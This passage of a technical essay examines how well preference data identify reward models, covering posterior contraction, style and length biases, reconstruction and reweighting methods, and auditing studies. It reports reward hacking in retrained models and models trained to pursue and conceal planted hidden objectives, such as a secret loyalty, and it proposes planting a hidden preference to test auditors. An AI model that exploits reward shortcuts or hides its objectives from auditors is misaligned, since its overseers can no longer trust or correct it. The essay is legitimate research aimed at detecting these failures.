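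*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning about language models that judge other models' answers. If a judge is biased towards long responses and nobody has unbiased labels, collecting more of its judgements "only refines the biased estimate". Sonali Parbhoo co-wrote both this paper and the audit.

The detoxified model may pose a similar problem. On a fixed set of high-risk prompts, between about 12% and 26% of the original models' continuations were toxic, and most of the detoxified models reduced this to 2% or less. Given one continuation from each model, a reward based only on whether a text is toxic would identify the detoxified model's continuation in at most 63% of pairs, by getting 26% right and guessing on the rest. The inferred reward reached 75% on its test pairs. It may reflect differences in the degree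 of toxicity, since training also rewarded small reductions in the toxicity score, or unrelated habits that the model picked up in training. If the two always occur together, more pairs from the same two models won't show which one the reward depends on.

### One round or five?

A further problem is that the number of rounds alone can't explain the gap between −196 and −897. Using each posterior as the next prior is exact when every update is exact, as *Streaming Variational Bayes* (2013) explains, so the same data give the same posterior in one round or five. The mean-field precisions wouldn't depend on the number of rounds either if p(1 − p) stayed the same, because each round adds its own term. The gap must therefore come from the amount of data, from changes in p(1 − p), or from errors in the approximation or its optimization.

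Bou and colleagues don't state how many pairs the single round used. They call the posterior after round 1 "single-round inference" when they discuss retraining, which suggests that the single round used a fifth of the data. The numbers are roughly consistent with this. If the head has 2,048 weights and a prior variance of 1, the typical precision rises from 1 to 1.10 in the single round and to 1.55 after five rounds, an increase about 5.5 times as large. If the single round did use a fifth of the data, the comparison would show only that more data narrow a posterior. But Bou and colleagues also report that accuracy rose over the rounds, while the single round's accuracy is higher than that of round 5, so the single round may not be round 1. If it used all the pairs, the extra contraction after five rounds doesn't reflect extra evidence.

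Splitting the data can even do harm when the updates are approximate. Errors that are negligible in each update may add up, and *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2025) derives conditions under which the total stays small. A mean-field update discards the correlations between weights, so the next round starts from a prior that is too confident along the poorly identified directions.

Suppose an auditor has processed the 400 comparisons of length and quality and then collects 40 pairs in which one answer is better and the other is longer. These pairs add 20 to the precision of θ₁ − θ₂. The true precision beforehand is 3, so the estimate should move 87% of the way to the value that best fits the new pairs. The mean-field precision is already 101, so the estimate moves only 17% of the way. The mean-field update gives little weight to the most informative comparisons because they came last.

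### How far did the weights narrow?

The log-determinant of −897 is large in magnitude because it is a sum over many weights. The head probably has 2,048 weights, since a configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, gives Llama-3.2-1B an internal state with 2,048 entries. Bou and colleagues don't state the prior variance, but it can't be much less than 1, because fitting only narrows the distribution and the single round ended with a typical (geometric-mean) variance of 0.91.

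If the prior variance is 1, the typical variance after five rounds is 0.65. The standard deviation is then about 20% smaller than the prior's, which corresponds to 0.22 nats of conditional information per weight. With a wider prior, the contraction would be larger. The total of −897 also doesn't show how the narrowing is distributed across the weights. It would be the same if 200 weights had a variance of 0.011 and the other 1,848 still had their prior variance.

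For the same reason, log-determinants of models of different sizes aren't comparable. Bou and colleagues report −1,285 for Llama-3.1-8B, lower than for the smaller model, and take this as a sign that larger models make the reward more identifiable. But the larger model's internal state has 4,096 entries, so its typical variance is 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the smaller model. If the priors were the same, the average weight was less well determined in the larger model. On a second task, with reward from a helpfulness model, the larger model again had the lower log-determinant (−1,184, compared with −778) but the higher typical variance (0.75, compared with 0.68).

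Good calibration would be some evidence against an overconfident posterior, but the published figures are hard to interpret. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. When a model gets a pair wrong, it has given the true outcome a probability below 50%, so the squared difference is at least 0.25. With 24.8% of pairs wrong, the score can't be below 0.062, but the reported score is 0.053. The accuracy and the Brier score must therefore come from different pairs or from differently adjusted probabilities.

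The mean-field approximation was also avoidable, because the full precision matrix of a head this size is easy to invert. An auditor could compute this matrix and report how many of its eigenvalues are still close to the prior's, then look for pairs of texts that differ along the corresponding eigenvectors.

### Detecting unfamiliar text

The uncertainty estimates helped detect unusual inputs. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested how well three scores distinguished the resulting continuations from ordinary ones. The toxicity classifier's score had an AUC of about 0.55–0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The average reward under the posterior reached about 0.63–0.70, and the variance of the reward reached 0.86–0.88.

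This variance may have little to do with ambiguity in the objective. In a mean-field posterior, the variance of a text's reward is Σσᵢ²φᵢ², where σᵢ² is the variance of weight i and φᵢ is the text's standardised value for feature i. If the weights have similar variances, this sum is nearly proportional to the squared distance between the text and the average training text. Under the prior, all the σᵢ² are equal, so it is exactly proportional. The prior variance alone might therefore have been enough to detect the inserted keywords.

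Bou and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.989 between the reward variance and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a text is from the training data relative to the data's spread. They argue that this correlation and the contraction support reading the variance as real ambiguity about the reward. But *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (2025) proves that when the inverse Fisher information is used as the covariance matrix, the variance of a prediction is a Mahalanobis distance between gradients. In a linear head, the gradient of the reward is the feature vector. A strong correlation therefore follows largely from using a linear head, and we should expect one even if the preferences were meaningless.

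An auditor can still use the variance as a warning that the inferred reward is extrapolating. None of the three scores was a plain distance, so comparing the variance with one would be useful. Neither the variance nor a distance would reveal a shortcut that is common in the training data, because texts that contain it resemble the training texts. For example, if the preferred answers are usually longer, a long answer doesn't stand out.

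### Retraining on the inferred reward

The retraining test is stronger evidence because it optimizes a model against the inferred reward. Bou and colleagues retrained the original Llama-3.2-1B with the average reward under the posterior in place of the toxicity classifier. With the posterior from round 2 or later, toxicity fell about as much as it had with the classifier, and the training curves were similar. With the posterior from round 1, training was unstable, final toxicity was worse, and the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And".

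The later rewards probably capture a good part of what the classifier rewarded, at least on texts the model reached in training, because a reward that mostly tracked unrelated habits would be unlikely to reduce toxicity this much. The contrast with round 1 fits the pattern in earlier experiments, where optimization exposed errors that accuracy had missed. If the single round in the table is round 1, the reward that led to fragments was slightly more accurate on pairs than the one that didn't.

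Bou and colleagues attribute the failure to poor identifiability, but retraining used only the posterior's mean, so the posterior's width did not affect the result. The round-1 mean comes from a fifth as much data, so it would be noisier under any method. One could test whether width predicts reward hacking by fitting several rewards to equal amounts of data, using pairs that cover more directions for some than for others, and checking whether rewards with wider posteriors lead to reward hacking more often.

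### A reconstruction without a posterior

*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem with a single reward network and no posterior. For each prompt, the network learns to score one response from a model trained on a known reward above four responses from the original model. With two responses instead of five, this would be the Bradley–Terry model. Across five known reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards was 0.81–0.89, and their top-scoring tenths of responses overlapped by 89–93%.

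Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same behaviour, but say they need only one that explains it faithfully. But two reconstructions that each have a linear correlation of 0.89 with the true reward, about the average here, could have a correlation of only 0.58 with each other. Without a posterior or a comparison between reconstructions, an auditor can't tell where they would differ.

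They also retrained the original model on the reconstructed reward. GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of the model trained on the true reward 45.8–49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. In a comparison of methods, the reconstructed reward scored 48.1%, and direct preference optimization scored 49.6% without a reward model. A model's behaviour can thus be reproduced without explicitly reconstructing its reward, so the retraining test of Bou and colleagues can prove only a limited amount about their reconstructed reward.

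Beigi and colleagues examine the reward network's internal features instead of a posterior. They train a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an internal state into a few active features from a large dictionary, and calculate how much each feature adds to the score. They then flag features that contribute unusually large amounts on known examples of reward hacking. In a model with a length bias, they found 22 such features, including ones for restating points and adding unnecessary caveats. The total contribution of the flagged features detected hacked responses with an AUC of 0.86–0.91 in three settings. The method needs roughly 100–500 labelled examples of hacking, so it is poorly suited to finding a kind of hacking that nobody has noticed yet.

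## Can a poorly identified direction hide the goal a reward model encodes?

An unnoticed flaw could lie along a direction that the preferences barely constrain, where something other than the preferences sets the weight. That weight hardly affects how well the model predicts ordinary comparisons, but it matters once responses stop resembling the training data. The two-feature head shows how large these effects can be.

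On the 400 comparisons in which quality and length have a correlation of 0.98, ten steps of gradient descent on the average loss, with a step size of 1, remove 99.9% of the head's initial error in θ₁ + θ₂ but only 5% of its error in θ₁ − θ₂. Developers who stop when the loss levels off therefore keep most of the initial difference between the weights. Penalising large weights pulls this difference towards zero, which isn't neutral, because a head with equal weights rewards length as much as quality.

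The earlier head that puts its whole weight of 0.4 on length picked long answers of only average quality in the best-of-16 example, although the raters care only about quality. Yet its average loss is only about 0.0008 higher than the correct head's, so 400 comparisons typically favour the correct head by odds of 1.4 to 1. On new pairs of the same kind, its accuracy is 57.6%, compared with 57.8% for the correct head. It would take about 100,000 test pairs for this difference to reach two standard errors.

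Real networks can fail in the same way. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (*Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, 2019) trained image classifiers to recognise one attribute of a face, such as gender, from photographs in which it always coincided with another, such as wearing glasses. The classifiers were wrong on 1–6% of new photographs in which the attributes still coincided, and on 90–98% of those in which they did not.

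For reward models, the best evidence that starting weights can determine what the preference data leave open comes from the Gemma and Llama experiments of Christian and colleagues. In the underlying language models, the gap between "Love" and "Freedom" generally grew with model size. The difference they found between Gemma and Llama is systematic, unlike the effect of a random seed. An ensemble of reward models that all start from the same language model could therefore share an inherited value, and agreement among its members would not reveal it.

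### Anyone with the model can test it

Here, "hidden" means hidden from people who look only at the preferences and how well the model fits them. The trained model still encodes one definite objective, so comparing a better answer with a longer one just once is enough to expose the faulty head, because it scores the longer answer higher.

Christian and colleagues use a form of such testing called exhaustive token search. They score every token in the vocabulary as a complete reply to a prompt, which finds the best and worst one-token replies with certainty. But the number of possible replies grows quickly with length. The roughly 85,500 tokens that Gemma and Llama share can form over seven billion two-token replies and about 2 × 10⁴⁴ nine-token ones. For longer replies, the group's earlier work used an optimisation method from jailbreaking research, which finds high-scoring replies but can't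 guarantee that they are the best.

Christian and colleagues found that Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models scored words for authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity differently. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the differences went in the same direction whether the prompt asked for the greatest thing or the worst thing. A model that valued loyalty more should give it a lower score when the prompt asks for the worst thing, so these differences may concern the words themselves more than the values.

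Since nobody can test every response, poorly identified directions might help by suggesting where to look. Madras and colleagues tested this idea with a score for each input, which measures how much of the gradient of the model's prediction with respect to its weights lies along directions in which the training loss is nearly flat. For a linear reward head, the feature difference Δφ replaces the gradient. If θ₁ − θ₂ is the flat direction, a better and longer answer scores 0, and a better but shorter one scores 1.41.

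In tables of data, Madras and colleagues added features that were combinations of existing ones, then broke this relationship in some test cases. Their score detected those cases better than three methods based on distance from known data. Results on the photographs were mixed. The version of the score described above had an AUC between 0.36 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. A version based on the gradient of the loss reached 0.77 and 0.68 for gender but only about 0.45 for attractiveness, close to the result from using the classifier's own lack of confidence. One possible reason is that a network trained to detect glasses has few features left that represent gender separately. A last-layer posterior has the same weakness when training has merged two features.

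### Wrong goals that the preferences support

A reward model can also encode the wrong objective, such as a preference for longer responses, along a direction that the data determine very well. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of 74,508 comparisons, in the middle of the 56–63% range for public datasets. A model with a single weight for "this response is longer" would estimate that weight at 0.405 with a standard error of 0.0075. With a standard normal prior, the data provide 4.9 nats of information about the weight, so no identifiability measure would show a problem.

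This estimate can be precise and still misrepresent what the raters want. For example, they may prefer thorough answers, which tend to be long. If the model has no good feature for thoroughness or correctness, it will use length as a substitute. More data won't correct this, just as more judgements don't correct the biased judge described by Frauen and colleagues. They suggest remedies such as sensitivity analysis, which examines how much a conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

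RM-Bench measures how much a reward model relies on such substitutes. A language model rewrites each correct and incorrect response to give three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every version of the correct response with every version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The correct response has the richer style in three of them (the easy split), the styles match in three (normal), and the incorrect response has the richer style in three (hard). The Gemma 2 9B reward model of Wang and colleagues did worse than guessing on the hard split as a whole. On the hard mathematics comparisons it scored only 21.4%, so it preferred the incorrect response with the richer style almost four times out of five.

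*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) provides similar evidence. It reports a correlation of 0.488 between response length and the scores of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

An analyst can find some of these cues without a reward model. *UNMASK* (2026) searches labelled pairs for surface features that predict the preferred response, and found several in RewardBench 2. Markdown headers were predictive in factual questions, and a teacherly opening was predictive in mathematics. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. But the raters may have wanted refusals there, so a predictive cue isn't necessarily spurious. For questions that test precise instruction following, none of the 95 candidate features was significant, which could mean that no cue exists or that the search couldn't represent it.

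### Patterning: changing the bias by reweighting pairs

Wang and colleagues reduced the style bias without collecting new comparisons. Their method, patterning, estimates how each training pair affects the bias and then changes how much each pair counts in training. It starts from the Langevin samples around the trained model. For every sampled set of weights, they recorded the loss on each training pair and on each RM-Bench split. The susceptibility of a split to a pair is

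χ = −Cov(loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss),

where the covariance is taken over the samples. Counting a pair more heavily shifts the posterior towards the weights that fit it well. If those weights also have a low loss on the hard split, the expected loss on that split falls.

For example, suppose half the samples are the head (2, 0) and half are (0, 2). A pair whose better answer is shorter has a loss of 0.13 under the first head and 2.13 under the second. A hard split of similar pairs has the same two losses, so the covariance is 1 and the susceptibility is −1. A pair whose better answer is longer has a loss of 0.13 under both heads. If nearly all the training pairs are of this kind, such a pair has a susceptibility close to zero, and giving it more weight does not reduce the bias.

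With three splits and 74,508 pairs, the susceptibilities form a matrix with three rows. Wang and colleagues chose a target change in the losses, dμ = (2, −1, −2) for the easy, normal and hard splits, to make the model worse when style helps and better when it misleads. The pseudo-inverse of the matrix, χ⁺, gives the smallest reweighting that would produce this change if the response were linear. The new weight of pair j is

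ρⱼ = 1 + α(χ⁺dμ)ⱼ,

where α sets the strength. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected responses. They then trained a new reward model on the reweighted data. They also tried a finer target that treats five subject areas separately.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
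| Target with 3 losses | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Target with 15 losses | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With the simpler target, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the hard split and fell by 14.0 points on the easy one. The gap shrank from 45 points to 17, while overall accuracy hardly changed. One would expect this if the model relied less on style without getting better at judging content. The gap disappeared for chat questions but stayed the same for code.

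The reweighting also reduced easy-split accuracy on harmless questions that a model should answer, from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, which also weakened the evidence against unnecessary refusals. Restoring their weights to 1 and retraining recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy while preserving the improvement on the hard split.

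The original dataset therefore contained pairs that could move the model away from style, so the bias was not a structural ambiguity. However, the preferences alone didn't determine the direction of the correction. That came from the correct answers in RM-Bench, the benchmark also used to measure the result. Reversing some of the raters' choices is also a bigger change than giving them less weight.

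How strongly a model learns to reward style from a given pair also seems to depend partly on the model family. The same pair weights improved hard-split accuracy by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B.

An auditor who searched only the poorly identified directions could miss length bias. They could find it by searching the preference data for cues, but that method can't reveal a value that came from the starting weights.

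### Directions that change no score

Most flat directions in a deep network may be harmless. Moving along a weight symmetry leaves the network's outputs exactly unchanged. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) study directions that leave the outputs nearly unchanged. They change a trained network's weights and measure the average squared change in its outputs on a set of probe inputs. They then count how many of the most influential directions they need to recover the network's performance.

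Matveev and colleagues trained small networks to imitate another network of fixed width. Until the imitator was as wide as the original, each additional neuron added about 10.8 influential directions. Beyond that width, each added only 1.7, although every neuron had 21 parameters. In networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the number of influential directions kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. They studied only small networks, so neither pattern necessarily holds for a large reward model.

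Their main experiments used training inputs as the probe set. On such inputs, a direction can look harmless because the training data never varied along it. With perfectly correlated quality and length, changing θ₁ − θ₂ affects no score difference in the training pairs, just like a true symmetry. To tell the two apart, an auditor needs a second set of responses, preferably ones that the language model could write under strong optimisation. For a linear head, one can rank directions v by

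vᵀHv / vᵀΛv,

where Λ is the posterior precision matrix and H is the average of ΔφΔφᵀ over pairs from the second set. If quality and length vary independently there with variance 1, the ratio is 1/3 for θ₁ − θ₂ and 1/199 for θ₁ + θ₂ (both scaled as before). A direction that changes no score difference in the second set has a ratio of zero, however flat it is. The criterion of Han and colleagues for choosing comparisons combines the same two ingredients.

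This ranking makes the search much easier, but if no responses in the second set differ in the property that the reward model wrongly favours, the ratio will be zero for that direction too.

### Inspecting the reward model directly

Another approach ignores the posterior and examines how the trained model produces its scores. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides an open-source library for this. The reward head computes the score from the final hidden state, which is the sum of contributions from the token embedding and each layer's attention and feed-forward components. Multiplying each contribution by the head's weights therefore splits the score exactly into one part per component.

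A component's contribution to the score doesn't show how much it caused the score. Nadaf compared the two in Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, reward models with 8 billion parameters, by replacing each component's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected one. For one helpfulness pair in the Skywork model, the last feed-forward layer made the largest contribution, 5.6 points, but intervening on the first feed-forward layer had the largest effect, 30.3 points. Across 64 components, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 in the Skywork model and −0.03 in ArmoRM, though over only three pairs per model. A mismatch is still unsurprising, since an early layer affects the score mainly through later layers, and the sum counts that effect as part of their contributions.

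Nadaf also extracted directions in the hidden state for concepts such as verbosity and measured how closely they align with the reward head. In the Skywork model, verbosity had a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the head, which suggests that the model rewards long-winded text, but it penalised length in a behavioural test with three pairs. Confidence and hedging, which are nearly opposites, had similar alignments (0.26 and 0.25), so the extracted directions may share a component that has little to do with the named concepts. Nadaf warns that the behavioural samples are too small for firm conclusions.

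*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses only the reward model's scores. It takes 50 preference pairs, generates possible explanations for the reward model's choices, and edits the responses to test whether the scores change as each explanation predicts. It keeps an explanation as a potential bias only if it passes this test and the reward model disagreed with the human preference on that pair. Passing the test is stronger evidence than a plausible description, but the sample limits what the method can find. If a bias affects 1% of pairs, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none of them.

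An auditor could combine inspection with identifiability analysis to find which of the reward model's judgements the comparisons barely tested. With fixed features, the auditor can use the eigenvectors of Λ to split the head's weight vector into a well-determined part and a poorly determined part, then compute how much each contributes to a score difference. For the faulty head with weights (0, 0.4), the preference for a better and longer answer comes entirely from θ₁ + θ₂, which the data support, while the preference for a longer answer over a better one comes entirely from θ₁ − θ₂, which the comparisons barely tested.

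### Audits with planted objectives

Researchers can test auditing methods by planting an objective and checking whether auditors find it. In the best-known example, Anthropic's 2025 study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, researchers taught a language model a list of 52 supposed biases of reward models and trained it to exploit them and hide that it was doing so. Three of the four auditing teams discovered the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

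*AuditBench* extends the idea to 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. Its best tool, which used a second model to write varied passages for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine the model's internal states helped with some models but did worse than the best conversational tools.

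The tools' success depended heavily on how the behaviour had been planted. Average success across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that objectives planted through narrow training may leave clearer traces than those that emerge in other ways.

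Tools that compare a model with its predecessor can use these traces. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated text and list the tokens whose scores rose most often. On a model trained with the 52 biases, one pass produced tokens related to about a third of them. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, planted three objectives in each of two language models, including promoting a fictional dessert brand. Their method ranked a feature for the planted objective first in all six cases.

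These results offer only indirect evidence about reward models. Every planted objective was in a language model, which can generate text, including answers and confessions, while a reward model only returns a score. The objectives also came from training data that strongly supported them, whereas a value along a poorly identified direction has no such support. In *AuditBench*, each behaviour was trained with 3,000 demonstrations or 40,000 documents, so anyone with access to that data could have read what the model had learned.

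*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer because it plants the bias in the reward, as a bonus of 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0 for a chosen shortcut, and records when the language model starts to exploit it. At every bonus size, the model took longer to discover shortcuts that were initially less closely linked to the task. A reward for something unrelated to the task could therefore go unnoticed through much of training. The experiment did not measure how well any preference data determined the planted reward.

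### A missing experiment

No published study appears to have planted a preference along a direction measured to have low information and then asked auditors to find it. Such a study could start with a property that people can easily describe, such as American or British spelling, and remove every training pair whose responses differ in it. The remaining comparisons would then contain no direct evidence about whether to reward either spelling.

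The researchers would plant a preference for American spelling through the starting weights or by editing the reward head. Moving a linear head a distance c along a direction raises the total training loss by about ½kc², where k is the precision that the data add in that direction. In the example of 400 comparisons, moving the weight of 0.4 from quality to length adds 0.3 nats, while moving the head equally far along θ₁ + θ₂ would add 32. The researchers could use this calculation to predict how visible the planted preference should be to someone who checks only the fit.

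They could then return 10, 100 or 1,000 spelling comparisons with evenly split labels to the training set. If the feature differs by one unit in each pair and the other weights are known, the standard deviation of the spelling weight would fall from 1 to 0.53, 0.20 or 0.06. Retraining with each number of comparisons would show how much information it takes to remove the planted preference. For comparison, some models should have an equally strong preference that the training data support, and others should have no planted preference.

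Separate groups of auditors would receive different kinds of access:

- the preference data and the model's test accuracy;
- the ability to score any response;
- the ability to score any response, plus pairs that differ along poorly identified directions;
- the ability to score any response, plus the same number of pairs that differ along random directions.

If the hiding argument is right, the first group will fail and the second can succeed, provided it thinks to test spelling. The comparison between the last two groups matters most for identifiability analysis. If auditors given the poorly identified directions found the preference no sooner than those given random ones, the posterior would not be a useful guide to hidden objectives, even if it correctly described what the data left open. The researchers should also count false alarms on the unmodified models, since auditors will probably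 find other oddities.

The experiment would need more than one planting method, because the method mattered so much in *AuditBench*. A further stage could train language models on the altered rewards to see whether the spelling preference affects what they write. Nadaf proposes a related test for *reward-lens* that would leave one aspect of quality out of a reward model's evaluation and try to predict which aspect a language model trained on that reward model will neglect.

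Spelling is a relatively easy case because auditors have a name for it. Many poorly identified directions in a hidden layer may not correspond to any property people recognise. Auditors could then find that two responses receive very different scores but be unable to describe what the model is rewarding.
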